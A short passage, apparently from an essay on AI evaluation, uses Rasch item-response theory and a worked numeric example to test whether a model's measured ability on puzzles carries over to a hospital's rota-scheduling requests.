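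Truong and colleagues claim such transfer only between tests with the same measurement objective, and the hospital does not yet know whether its puzzles and rotas share one. It can assume that they do and test the assumption. It first uses the results of earlier models that attempted both sets to put all the difficulties on one scale. Suppose the puzzles then give a new model an ability of 1, and the hospital has 60 rota requests, 20 each at difficulties 0, 1 and 2. Rasch's formula predicts success rates of 73%, 50% and 27%, or 30 good rotas in all, with a typical chance variation of about four. If the model produces only 20, the ability that the puzzles measured has probably not carried over to rotas, and the hospital should read the failed rotas before it trusts any other model's puzzle scores.
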